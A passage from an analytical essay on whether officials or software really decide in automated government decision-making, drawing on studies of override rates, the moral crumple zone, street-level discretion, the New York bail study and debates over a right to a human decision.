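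There is a reasonable case for asking officials to explain overrides. Governments often adopt algorithms to limit arbitrary or biased discretion, and a written reason makes it harder for an official to favour one claimant over another. It can also help the designers find a faulty rule. If Ruiz explains that the software missed a scanned letter, someone can fix the problem for the next claimant. Requiring reasons for approvals as well would keep these benefits, and an unexplained approval can be just as arbitrary as an unexplained override.

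If having to explain rejections discourages officials from rejecting drafts, rejections should rise when an agency drops the requirement or also requires reasons for approvals. The additional rejections should include drafts that were wrong. If the rejection rate doesn't change, the burden was probably too small to matter. If it rises but most of the additional rejections are mistakes, the requirement was mostly preventing officials from rejecting sound drafts.

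### Who takes the blame

Elish's term "moral crumple zone" comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person nearest to an automated system can likewise absorb the blame for failures she had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Suppose Ruiz signs the draft, Marsh appeals, and the tribunal finds the letter. The decision has Ruiz's name on it, and the agency can truthfully say that a caseworker reviewed and approved it. The manager who set forty files a day and the designer who left out scanned documents do not appear in the correspondence.

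In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents that call for human oversight and concluded that these policies let agencies and vendors shift accountability for an algorithm's harms onto lower-level staff. The documents show who is responsible for catching errors, but finding out who actually gets blamed would take complaint files and disciplinary records.

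Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) reports that the president of China's top court, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must remain "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. Judges therefore cannot use the software as an excuse. But where a platform leaves them little room to write their own views, they must answer for judgments they had little part in shaping.

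The moral crumple zone, in which an official takes the blame for a system's error, seems to conflict with the claim that officials get into more trouble for a wrong override than for a wrong approval. If Ruiz is blamed for approving a bad draft, she has a reason to check it. The two claims can both hold if she is blamed for either mistake but blamed more for a wrong override, because she can point to the system's record only when she has followed it.

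Suppose a wrong override causes Ruiz twice as much trouble as a wrong approval, and she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a draft is wrong. If a wrong approval causes her 1 unit of trouble, she can expect 0.6 units on average from approving and 0.8 from overriding, because there is a 40 per cent chance that the draft is right and overriding it would cause 2 units. She therefore protects herself by signing a draft that she believes is probably wrong. Overriding is safer for her only if she is more than two-thirds sure of the error, or more than three-quarters sure if a wrong override causes three times as much trouble.

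In such an office, nearly all overrides would be correct, because officials would attempt only the obvious ones. A manager could mistake this for good judgement. Interviews or case notes would reveal that officials also approved drafts they had doubts about. Evidence that managers treat wrongful overrides and wrongful approvals alike would count against the mechanism. The effect could even reverse in an agency that had just been through a scandal over wrongful debts, where officials might be more afraid of approving another wrongful debt than of overriding a correct draft.

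### Targets and lost practice

Ruiz has 12 minutes for each file because her managers expect 40 a day. Spatola argues that time pressure, productivity targets and standardised work move people from careful scrutiny towards routine acceptance, especially when the system has usually been helpful.

The Home Office's assurance that it has no targets for acceptances does not rule this out. A target for the number of cases closed would still favour whichever answer is quicker. Large volumes also do not prove that reviews are hasty. Computer Weekly cites Home Office figures showing more than 1,700 reviews with the GPS tag tool over 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day, but whether that is a heavy load depends on how many caseworkers shared it.

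If targets shorten review, the same official should catch fewer errors when her queue is longer, and more of her mistakes should come late in the day or just before a deadline. Her review times should also become more uniform. It is a bad sign if an eighty-page file gets the same forty seconds as a two-page file, but a short average review time could mean that most cases are easy. If managers halved the queue and officials caught no more errors than before, time would not be the main obstacle. Ruiz, for example, could spend an hour on Marsh's summary and still not learn about the letter.

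Time away from the work may also make officials worse at it. Spatola found that, over time, people came to rely more on a system that gave them direct answers than on one that supported their own deliberation. That reliance later made them less able to detect even obvious errors in the system's guidance. He also found that human expertise influenced people's decisions more than algorithmic expertise did.

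A loss of vigilance during an experiment is different from a loss of skill over several years. A caseworker may stay vigilant but forget how to trace a payment or question an employer, or may keep those skills but stop checking. An official might regain her vigilance after one bad error, but skills take longer to rebuild.

Declining skill would make every later check slower and less likely to find errors. If Ruiz's full check slowed from 45 minutes to an hour and found 60 per cent of the errors instead of 80, she would need about 42 hours of checking to find one error, up from 23. She would then have even less reason to check, and so would get even less practice.

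An agency could test for this by giving officials some files without a draft and comparing their work with their own earlier results, or with the work of colleagues who have never used the system. If experienced users did just as well, the worry would be misplaced for that kind of case. They might even do better, since reading thousands of competent drafts may have taught them something. The comparison becomes harder as staff who learned the job without drafts leave.

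## Two arguments that people remain in charge

In all seven mechanisms, Ana Ruiz accepts what the software gives her. Researchers who study front-line officials have reason to doubt this, because such officials have long got around rules that their managers wrote to bind them. Other researchers accept that Ruiz has lost control but say she lost it to the people who designed, bought and authorised the software. Both groups deny that the software is in charge.

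### Discretion at the front desk

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) is the classic account of officials' power. It covers police officers, teachers, welfare workers and other "street-level bureaucrats" who deal directly with the public and have wide discretion over what people get. Lipsky argued that their decisions, routines and shortcuts effectively become the agency's policy. A legislature can create a housing benefit, but what Daniel Marsh receives depends on how someone like Ruiz handles his file.

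Adding rules does not necessarily reduce this discretion. Lipsky noted that welfare regulations were encyclopedic and constantly changing, so officials could apply them only selectively. He also thought the work was hard to program, because some situations are too complicated for a fixed format and others depend on things about the person that age, income and address do not capture. Ruiz may remember Marsh mentioning his sister's loan on the phone, although no field on her screen records it.

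Officials also resist rules they think are wrong. US Veterans Administration hospitals could once treat outpatients only if they needed care before an expected admission. Doctors put many patients in this category, but few were ever admitted. When the administration began to allow outpatient treatment, one hospital took 148 patients under the new policy in five months, while the number in the old category fell from 122 to 73. Fifty-one patients moved from the old category to the new one. Lipsky inferred that the doctors had been listing outpatients as future inpatients so they could treat them as they thought best.

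Officials can use the same freedom to discriminate. In December 1968, the Boston Housing Authority tried to racially integrate its housing projects by offering applicants places only in the three projects with the most vacancies. Some staff wanted to keep favouring elderly, poor white applicants. They told these applicants how to qualify as emergencies and gave everyone else the routine treatment, and the plan failed.

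Software that assigned the flats automatically might have stopped the Boston staff, but similar software in the hospitals would have stopped the doctors too. Busch and Henriksen found a similar trade-off in *Digital discretion*, a review of 44 articles from 1998 to January 2017. They suggest that technology that influences or replaces officials' discretion can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones.

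Distrust of software could give officials another reason to decide for themselves. Spatola found that human expertise influenced people more than algorithmic expertise, which gives this some support. But Ruiz could doubt every draft in her queue and still approve them all because of the burden a rejection places on her.

### Steering a score through its inputs

An official who cannot easily reject an algorithm's result may still be able to change its inputs. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) describes child-welfare caseworkers doing this with CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths), an assessment they fill in about a child in foster care. An algorithm uses their scores to set the rate foster parents receive. When foster parents think the rate is too low, caseworkers change the scores to produce a higher one. Many caseworkers felt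 this was their only way to exercise discretion.

Suppose the software behind Marsh's draft adds up points and drafts a reduction whenever the total is 50 or more. The weights here are invented.

| Item | Original entry | Points | After Ruiz's changes | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular deposits that match no declared income | Yes (from bank data) | 30 | Yes (from bank data) | 30 |
| Source of the deposits | Unknown | 25 | Family member | 10 |
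| Contact with the claimant this year | None | 15 | Phone call | 0 |
| Total | | 70 | | 40 |

If Ruiz phones Marsh and records what she learns, the total falls to 40 and the software drafts no reduction. Both of her entries are true. But she could also leave "unknown" in the file of a claimant she disliked, even if she knew where his money came from. She overrides nothing in either case, so an office where officials steer many results could report an override rate of zero.

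Ruiz can steer only if she can make an entry by hand, has some idea of how it affects the total, and can make it before the decision goes out. Steering can also make the record less accurate. One child-welfare supervisor complained that staff worked on getting the right rate for foster parents while paying little or no attention to the child's mental health needs. Another pointed out that the rate falls when a child's needs fall, which gives caseworkers a reason to keep the recorded needs high. Caseworkers who do this are also under pressure to keep the child's placement going, so their choice is not entirely free. Staff accounts like these show that steering happens, but not how many scores it changes.

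The main reply is that officials lose this power as data begin to arrive automatically. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes Dutch officials whose remaining discretion lay mostly in interpreting forms and manipulating what they entered. During the 1990s, agencies automated the entry of forms as well. Suppose the software in Ruiz's office used the payment reference to fill in the source of the deposits as "unknown". Her phone call would then lower the total only to 55, and the draft would still appear.

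Dutch child benefit shows that officials may have little data left to enter. When a municipality registers a birth, the data go to the Social Insurance Bank, which automatically prepares an application for the parents to check. In 2014, computers made 77 per cent of child benefit decisions. They also decided about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns people submitted each year.

These figures leave roughly 1.1 million tax returns a year for officials, and the cases that software cannot handle may be the ones where judgement matters most. Zouridis and colleagues also cite Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), who found that officials in highly automated agencies kept some freedom to interpret cases, though it was hidden. Still, the software determines which returns reach an official.

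Lipsky's account covers only officials who regularly deal with citizens, and he recognised that some of them, such as officers handling gun permits, have little discretion. If Ruiz never speaks to Marsh and plays no part in collecting the data, she has lost most of what made Lipsky's officials powerful.

### From street level to system level

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces that loss at the Dutch student grants office. Its officials once knew many of their students and had great freedom in deciding what to give them. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department once refused a grant to a student he had seen arriving by car.

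The office began using computers in the mid-1960s. Delegation had inverted by the early 1980s, when officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications but "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's decisions. After a new law in 1986, clerks entered the forms, the computer made and printed each decision, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected.

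Bovens and Zouridis call an office "screen-level" when officials work through a computer that structures their decisions, and "system-level" when routine cases no longer need an official. In their view, discretion moved to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turned the law into software. These people have to define vague terms and decide how to connect one agency's data to another's. For example, somebody interpreted the rules on travel expenses for the student grants software, which applied that interpretation to every student. An administrative court later rejected it, which shows that another interpretation was available.

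They limit this argument to large "decision-making factories" that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and they expect the change to come more easily where the law has an if-then structure. Marsh's benefit only partly has that structure. Deducting a pound for every pound of income is easy to program, but deciding whether a deposit is income may require someone to read a letter.

Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for Tech Policy Press, extends the argument to AI systems that pursue several objectives and act continuously. He argues that many bad outcomes occur when a system works exactly as designed. A reviewer at the end sees the effects of earlier choices about goals, data and trade-offs, but often not the choices themselves. Santoro uses the term "oversight fallacy" for attaching accountability to the visible outcomes when authority was delegated earlier, in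 the system's design and authorisation. In Marsh's case, the decisive choices were to treat unmatched deposits as earnings and to leave out scanned documents. More time might help Ruiz catch the resulting errors, but the software would keep producing them.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026) are more suspicious of the people who develop, buy and deploy these systems. They treat the public as the principal and these people as its agents, whose interests may differ from the public's. They argue that automation "relocates discretion" to these agents. Their example is a tool that Amazon developed to screen job applications. It learned from the company's past hiring, which had favoured men, and so disadvantaged women. The biased decisions of individual recruiters had become a single decision about how to design the software.

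Cofone and Strandburg argue that such decision-makers may also use secrecy to hide poor work or self-serving choices. A common justification for secrecy is that people would game a system if they knew how it worked. The Home Office made this argument to the ICO about its immigration tool. The risk may be real, but secrecy also keeps outsiders from seeing what the designers chose. Technical opacity can itself be a choice, if a designer picks a model that nobody can interpret when a transparent one would do nearly as well.

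Cofone and Strandburg suggest looking at which way the errors fall. Suppose that 60 of every 1,000 drafts in Ruiz's office are wrong, and that 55 of those take money from claimants while only 5 overpay them. The overall error rate of 6 per cent doesn't show this imbalance. The agency may have worked hard to prevent overpayments, which could bring it criticism, and done little about errors that cost claimants money. The imbalance could also have an innocent explanation, such as loans being harder to recognise than wages. They would therefore treat a strong imbalance as a reason to presume that more disclosure is needed, and allow the agency to rebut that presumption.

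"The rule-makers decide" can refer to the people who formally approve a system or to the people who shape it. Zouridis and colleagues point out that a minister or senior manager must formally approve every new application or link between systems. But at the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of software developers with no formal authority proposes the ideas and in practice steers much of the development. A manager who approves their proposals without being able to assess them is in much the same position as Ruiz.

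### Can software be a principal?

Another argument against calling the system the principal is that software has no interests, whereas a principal in economic models has interests that the agent is supposed to serve. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) models the oversight of algorithms with a human agent who designs a prediction algorithm and a human principal who regulates its use. The algorithm is something the agent chooses and, like a contract, is not one of the parties.

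In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) reach a related conclusion from the idea of moral agency, which they understand as the capacity to be responsible for one's actions. Public offices can hold people responsible because people care about their jobs, status and freedom, and so respond to penalties. Deleting a faulty program may protect the public, but it doesn't punish the program. Engineers can make software respond to incentives, but someone can just as easily remove that response or erase the memory it depends on.

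Responsibility therefore has to rest with people. Schmitz and Bryson call an arrangement an "ethics sink" if responsibility disappears in it, typically because people wrongly attribute that responsibility to an AI system. They argue that AI does not make ethics sinks inevitable, and that where one occurs, somebody designed the software or the office in a way that allowed it.

This is a good argument against the word "principal", and people who say the system decides would do better to avoid that word. But delegation inversion requires only that the system determine the decision, and it can do that without wanting anything, as a lottery machine does when it determines who wins. Marsh's benefit can depend on software that has no interest in his money, and Ruiz does not regain control just because nobody can punish the software.

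The lottery machine is also a problem for the claim that the rule-makers decide, because its operator chose to hold a draw but did not choose the winner. When designers write explicit rules, as they did for Dutch travel expenses, they decide how to treat a type of case. With a learned model, designers choose the training data, what the model should predict and the threshold for action. How the model treats three deposits from a sister results from training, and perhaps nobody ever considered such a case.

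Santoro imagines a city that lets a management system set its own intermediate goals. Investment moves towards high-performing neighbourhoods, and more police go to areas with more recorded incidents, which produces more records and more policing. No official can fully explain how the system resolved the trade-offs, because parts of it have adjusted automatically. Santoro uses the example to argue that authority lies in the system's design and authorisation, but it also suggests that the people who authorised the system did not choose these results.

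Older software can be hard to trace too. Zouridis and colleagues report that even IT experts could not isolate the decision rules in the Dutch child benefit and tax systems, which had grown over many years, although people had written those rules.

Schmitz and Bryson answer that officials can check whether a system gives correct results without understanding how it works, much as they can assess a colleague's work without knowing how his brain produced it. Rule-makers who deploy a model without arranging such checks are responsible for what follows. That seems right, but people can be responsible for decisions they don't control. Rule-makers control a learned model's decisions only as far as they can predict them or correct them afterwards.

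### What each position predicts

A low override rate is consistent with every position, because officials may be signing without checking, influencing the AI system's inputs, or following managers who discourage overrides. Other evidence could distinguish between these positions.

| | If the system decides | If officials decide | If rule-makers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override patterns | Few overrides, even of wrong drafts | Overrides where officials know something the file omits, or few overrides because they steer the inputs | Overrides rise or fall when managers change the rules, targets or penalties |
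| Who can change an outcome | No one can do so reliably | The official handling the case | A minister, manager or designer, often for many cases at once |
| After someone exposes an error | The error recurs, or a repair changes other results unexpectedly | Officials begin to catch similar errors before anyone changes the software | A change to the software or its rules stops the error across the office |

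If officials steer the inputs, their scores should bunch just to one side of the threshold. In Ruiz's office, there would be many more totals of 48 or 49 than of 50 or 51, or the reverse if officials wanted reductions. The bunching should shrink when the agency automates an input that officials used to enter by hand. A points system may also produce some totals more often than others without any steering, so an auditor would need to compare scores before and after officials edited them.

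An agency could also assign similar files to officials at random. If officials decide, the results should vary noticeably from one official to another. If the results hardly vary between officials but shift as soon as a manager moves the threshold from 50 to 60, the managers who set the rules have more control than the officials. This test would not show whether the managers knew which claimants the new threshold would affect. The agency could check that by asking them to predict the effects of a change before they make it. Their predictions might be poor if the system uses a learned model.

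What stops the error from happening again is a better guide to who was in control than who gets blamed. If a designer adds scanned letters to the search and the wrongful reductions stop, the rule-makers had the power to prevent them. If Ruiz and her colleagues start asking claimants about unexplained deposits and the reductions stop without any change to the software, officials had more control than the low override rate suggested. Blame is less reliable because an agency can discipline an official over evidence she never saw, and a minister can blame "the computer" for a rule that people wrote.

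Sometimes neither group can fully undo a mistake. In the Dutch systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, staff could not delete a decision once the software had stored it as a standard code. If the agency withdrew the decision, they could only add a note that it was inaccurate. Other agencies reuse such data, so a withdrawn decision could still affect what a person received from them.

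## The argument for letting the system decide openly

Software decided Daniel Marsh's case without processing his sister's letter, and Ana Ruiz signed the result. One response is to give Ruiz back control of such decisions, and another is to take her name off them. Supporters of the second say that where software decides better than officials would, the agency should let it decide and say openly that it does. Requiring Ruiz's signature makes Marsh wait while his file sits in her queue, and the signature leads him to believe that a person weighed his case.

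### Accuracy and consistency

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, start from the flaws in human decision-making. Officials get tired, look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and carry racial biases they may not notice. Groups often make this worse by suppressing dissent. Coglianese and Lai judge a particular tool by whether it does a particular task better than the people who do it now, even if it still makes errors.

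People are also inconsistent. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) define noise as unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same. They cite a US study of asylum cases randomly assigned to judges, in which one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent. Because the cases were assigned at random, the difference can't be explained by one judge having stronger cases.

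A scoring tool with fixed settings gives identical files identical scores, but a language model may not, because many products generate text partly at random. The consistency argument therefore fits older tools better. Consistency also means that mistakes are repeated, so software that ignores scanned letters will ignore them in every file. Coglianese and Lai answer that an agency can correct one algorithm more easily than it can retrain a large workforce. This is true, but someone has to notice the mistake first.

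Many people would still rather have a human decide. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes this preference as persisting even though algorithms generally do better at forecasting or at pursuing "a specified goal". In 2018, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective tool for locating defective water pipes after pressure from residents, and went back to a method that found far fewer. Flint is an easier case than most decisions about people, because everybody agreed on the goal and digging up a pipe shows whether the prediction was right.

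### The bail study

Bail decisions come closer than most government decisions to being predictions that someone can check later. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied New York City judges deciding whether to release defendants or jail them before trial. State law required the judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court.

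The data covered 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would miss court, then simulated using it to choose whom to jail. With the same number of people in jail, missed appearances (which the study calls "crime" for short) fell by up to 24.7 per cent. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing missed appearances. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

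Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge may have jailed someone because of something she saw in the courtroom that is not in the data. If so, the algorithm would wrongly predict the same risk for him as for a released defendant with the same record.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by using differences between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. If chance largely determines who gets which judge, their defendants should be similar. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour after release is known, have the algorithm jail the ten it rates riskiest, and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judge released. The algorithm still performed better in this comparison, which doesn't require guessing how anyone in jail would have behaved if released.

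But the method can only test what happens when the algorithm jails more people than the lenient judge did. The headline figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm also frees people whom judges had jailed, so they rest on assumptions about how those people would have behaved if released. The researchers tested how sensitive the results were to those assumptions, and a substantial gain seems likely even if its exact size is uncertain. The study also evaluates an algorithm that decides alone, so a city that only showed the scores to its judges might gain much less.

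### Whether adding a person helps

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). They did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations.

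The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, showed an average gain, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

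A reviewer could make a good system worse. For example, an official might review 1,000 drafts, correct a quarter of the wrong ones and mistakenly change 1 per cent of the sound ones.

| | 2% of drafts wrong | 10% of drafts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts before review | 20 | 100 |
| Errors the official corrects | 5 | 25 |
| Sound drafts the official spoils | 10 | 9 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 25 | 84 |

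The same official does harm in the first office and good in the second, and an agency that never measures her corrections cannot tell which she is doing.

Most of these experiments predate the language models that agencies now use. In a later trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those with their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the second group. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the trial cannot show how officials would do with current ones, but it suggests that people can gain little from an adviser that performs better than they do.

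In experiments, the person and the AI usually work from much the same material, but Ruiz could phone Marsh and get information the software didn't have. The meta-analysis therefore counts heavily against a reviewer who only rereads the summary, and much less against one who investigates.

### Should people have a right to a human decision?

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, asks what could justify such a right, which European data protection law already recognises in some form. He points out that people design and train every automated decision system, so the right must mean that a person exercises judgement after the software has classified someone.

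Huq finds no general justification for a right to a human decision. Software is often more accurate. It might also protect dignity better, since a welfare claimant may find it humiliating to have her life picked over by a hurried stranger who may simply dislike her. Huq considers this plausible but doesn't present it as a finding. The survey by Wuttke and colleagues gives it mixed support, because participants trusted a government more when it used beneficial AI but also felt less in control.

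The harder case for Huq is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story he takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Taylor was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the error was found only because a conscientious official looked into it. Huq accepts that human review helped Taylor, but he doubts that a general right to review would help people like her over time, because each extra step has costs and agencies might neglect the software. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* quotes him as saying that people are owed "a better machine decision rather than a reliably unreliable human one". He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce. At a minimum, the system would have to avoid flawed training data and meet common industry standards.

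This works better for future claimants than for the present one. If designers add scanned letters to the search, thousands of people benefit. But a system that meets every standard will still be wrong about some people, and Marsh needs a way to get his letter considered this month. That doesn't require a full human decision, but the agency does have to ask him what the deposits are before it takes his money.

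Huq also sets limits that people who quote him tend to leave out. Machine learning needs plenty of past data and a measurable outcome. He thinks it unsuitable for questions of cause and effect and for decisions with a moral component, which he wrote include many court decisions. He made the technical part of that judgement in 2020, and the models have improved enormously since, but better prediction does not determine which outcome a decision should aim for.

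Someone can accept his criticism of the existing right without accepting his remedy. *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), a later paper on the same European provision, concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". It argues that a human in the loop is not enough and calls for other legal mechanisms to foster human agency.

### Who answers for the decision

Coglianese and Lai think that full automation could make government more accountable. A learning algorithm needs a mathematically precise goal, whereas American courts have let Congress give agencies goals as vague as the "public interest". A precise goal helps an auditor, but it can be the wrong goal, and Huq notes that legislators sometimes leave a law's aims open on purpose so that its meaning can develop. Even a precise goal doesn't settle who must answer for the software when it takes Marsh's money.

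Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that comparing flawed humans with better machines leaves out the emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, which favours automation, concedes that a smarter and more accountable government might also be less empathic, but warns against overestimating the empathy of existing bureaucracies.

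Giving reasons is another requirement that does not depend on accuracy. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) describes how American courts supervise agencies that know far more than judges do. Judges who cannot tell whether a decision is correct can still check whether the agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons. Marsh's decision would fail that check because the letter was in the record and nobody considered it. But Caputo proposes holding AI systems to similar requirements, so a duty to give reasons does not by itself require a human. Software might produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached the result, but officials do this too.

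*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that some decisions need a human however good the software becomes. This "non-delegable core", an idea from earlier work by Engin and Hand (2025), covers decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or require moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. An accountable person must take part in making these decisions, and supervising from a distance or reviewing the output afterwards is not enough.

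Engin and colleagues accept that software can be more consistent than a human bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and contest, and their argument does not assume that people decide better. They argue that these improvements affect how well the system performs but not who bears responsibility for it. A second AI system that checks the first only adds another automated step. Having people write the rules is not enough either, because decisions in the core are those that rules written in advance do not settle.

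A sceptic could ask why the responsible person has to be present when a decision is made. Engin and colleagues themselves describe a tradition in which a minister answers for every decision made under her authority, including thousands she has never seen, and perhaps she could answer for a system's decisions in the same way. In that tradition, however, the official who made the decision can explain it and can lose her job over it. A minister who answers for a learned model can explain why she approved it, but often not why it singled out Marsh. That may be good enough for a small, correctable decision, but it seems much less adequate when the state locks someone up.

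The non-delegable core does not support Ruiz's signature either. Engin and colleagues criticise reviewers who lack the capacity or authority to contest an output, and they expect reviewers to face more pressure to defer as systems improve. They agree on this with people who would remove the reviewer altogether.

Schmitz and Bryson propose a "moral agency framework" with three rules for bringing AI into a bureaucracy:

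- Keep clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that AI affects.
- Make sure people can verify that the system's outputs are correct and appropriate.
- Introduce AI only where it does not impair the bureaucracy's legitimacy or its stewardship.

Legitimacy here means faithfully carrying out the laws that elected representatives make, and stewardship means keeping the state stable over the long term. An accountable person needs both room to decide and something to lose. Someone in a moral crumple zone has something to lose but no room to decide, which is roughly Ruiz's position.

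The stewardship rule complicates the case for consistency. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that officials with different moral outlooks correct one another, question instructions and sometimes blow the whistle. Asylum applicants suffer when judges vary as much as those in the American study. But a government that wanted to refuse nearly everyone would have to win over or replace many judges, while with a single system it might only have to change a threshold. Some variation is therefore worth having, though the study's range of 5 to 88 per cent seems too wide.

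### Renewing a licence

Leila Haddad, a fictional market trader, applies every year to renew her street-food licence. The council must renew it if she has paid the fee, holds valid insurance and has passed a hygiene inspection. Software can check all three records in seconds, and an official checking the same records would add little except delay.

Both sides can accept automatic renewal here. Engin and colleagues say the core does not apply to decisions that involve no fundamental right, coercion or irreversible harm. To satisfy the moral agency framework, the council could name a manager who answers for the system and have staff check a random sample of renewals against the records. It should also tell Haddad that software made the decision.

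They may disagree if the software refuses. Suppose the insurer has misspelled her name, so the software finds no policy. *A Right to a Better Decision* points to eBay's fully automated tool for settling disputes between buyers and sellers. People who use it are apparently more likely to return to the site than people who never had a dispute. A similar tool could let Haddad upload her certificate and correct the record within minutes. A defender of the non-delegable core might reply that losing her livelihood is serious enough to need a person. The council could avoid most of this dispute by keeping her old licence in force until it resolves the problem, so that the refusal does no lasting harm.

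The answer changes if the law also requires her to be a "fit and proper person" and she was convicted of assault ten years ago. Someone must then decide how much the old offence should count against a decade of good conduct, and under Huq's own test, software should not make that decision.

### Removing a child

Suppose a council must decide whether to take a four-year-old from his parents. A system trained on past cases estimates a 30 per cent chance of serious harm at home within a year.

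The missing-outcomes problem from the bail study is worse here. Nobody can observe what would have happened at home to children whom the council removed. Removal can also do harm, so the council needs to know whether this boy would be better off in care, and it cannot learn that from a prediction about his home. Even a perfect estimate of both risks would not settle how much danger justifies breaking up a family. Huq's limits exclude software from deciding such questions, and every criterion of the non-delegable core applies, so for now the two sides have little to disagree about.

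Coglianese and Engin and colleagues disagree about a system that does not exist, one that makes fewer mistakes than social workers. Suppose researchers could establish the right answer for 1,000 families, and social workers got 60 wrong while the system got 40 wrong. On the comparative test, the council would need a very good reason to keep the worse method, although Coglianese allows an exception for fundamental value choices and could apply it here. Engin and colleagues would keep the social worker in any case, so 20 more families would get the wrong decision, and some children would be left in danger. No accuracy study can refute their position, because it concerns what entitles the state to take a child. But such a study can show how many more wrong decisions would result, and defenders of the position should be willing to state that number.

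If the council accepts that drawback, the social worker has to make a real decision. She needs time to visit the home and hear from the parents, and she must be free to reject the score without being punished and required to explain the result in her own words. If she has only twelve minutes and a drafted recommendation, the software has decided to remove the boy, but his parents will believe she did.

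## How often officials depart from the system's output

Whether officials like Ana Ruiz decide their cases or only sign them is partly a question of fact. The override rate, the share of cases in which officials depart from the system's output, is the easiest figure for an agency to produce, but very little follows from it alone.

### What an override rate can show

Suppose a system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and that officials in two offices, Northfield and Southfield, each override it 30 times. Both offices report an override rate of 3 per cent. At Northfield, all 30 overrides correct errors, so the officials catch 60 per cent of the errors. At Southfield, the officials pick cases at random, so on average only 1.5 of their overrides fall on errors, and they catch about 3 per cent.

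Southfield's officials spoil 28 or 29 sound drafts on average. A high override rate is no more reassuring, because officials who overrode 300 drafts at random would spoil 285 sound ones.

The override rate limits the share of the system's errors that officials can correct. Each correction requires an override, so this share cannot exceed the override rate divided by the system's error rate.

| Override rate | Highest possible error-catch rate if 1% of outputs are wrong | If 5% are wrong | If 10% are wrong | If 20% are wrong |
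|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 60% | 12% | 6% | 3% |
| 3% | 100% | 60% | 30% | 15% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 25% |

Officials who override 0.6 per cent of a system's outputs may be reviewing them carefully if the system is excellent, but not if it is mediocre.

A high overall rate of catching errors can hide a much lower rate for one group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who ran experiments on how people use algorithmic advice, use the term "selective adherence" for following the advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Suppose that half of Northfield's 50 wrong drafts concern immigrants, and that officials correct all 25 errors affecting other claimants but only 5 of those affecting immigrants. The office then catches 60 per cent of errors overall, but only 20 per cent of those affecting immigrants.

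### Job centres in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the program used 24 pieces of information about each person. Eight, including age, gender and length of unemployment, came from registration, and the rest came from an interview at a computer. The questions sounded open, but staff had to match each reply to a list of permitted answers. The list for the question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 answers. The program then added up the points and proposed a profile.

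The profile largely determined what help a person could get. About two-thirds of people went into profile II, which had the widest range of programmes. Around 30 per cent went into profile III, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction. In practice, job centres offered this group little.

Staff could change a profile if they entered a justification. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), report the labour ministry's figures for the first half-year. Staff accepted 99.4 per cent of the profiles. No corrections were made by 51.7 per cent of the people doing the profiling, or by almost a third of the job centres.

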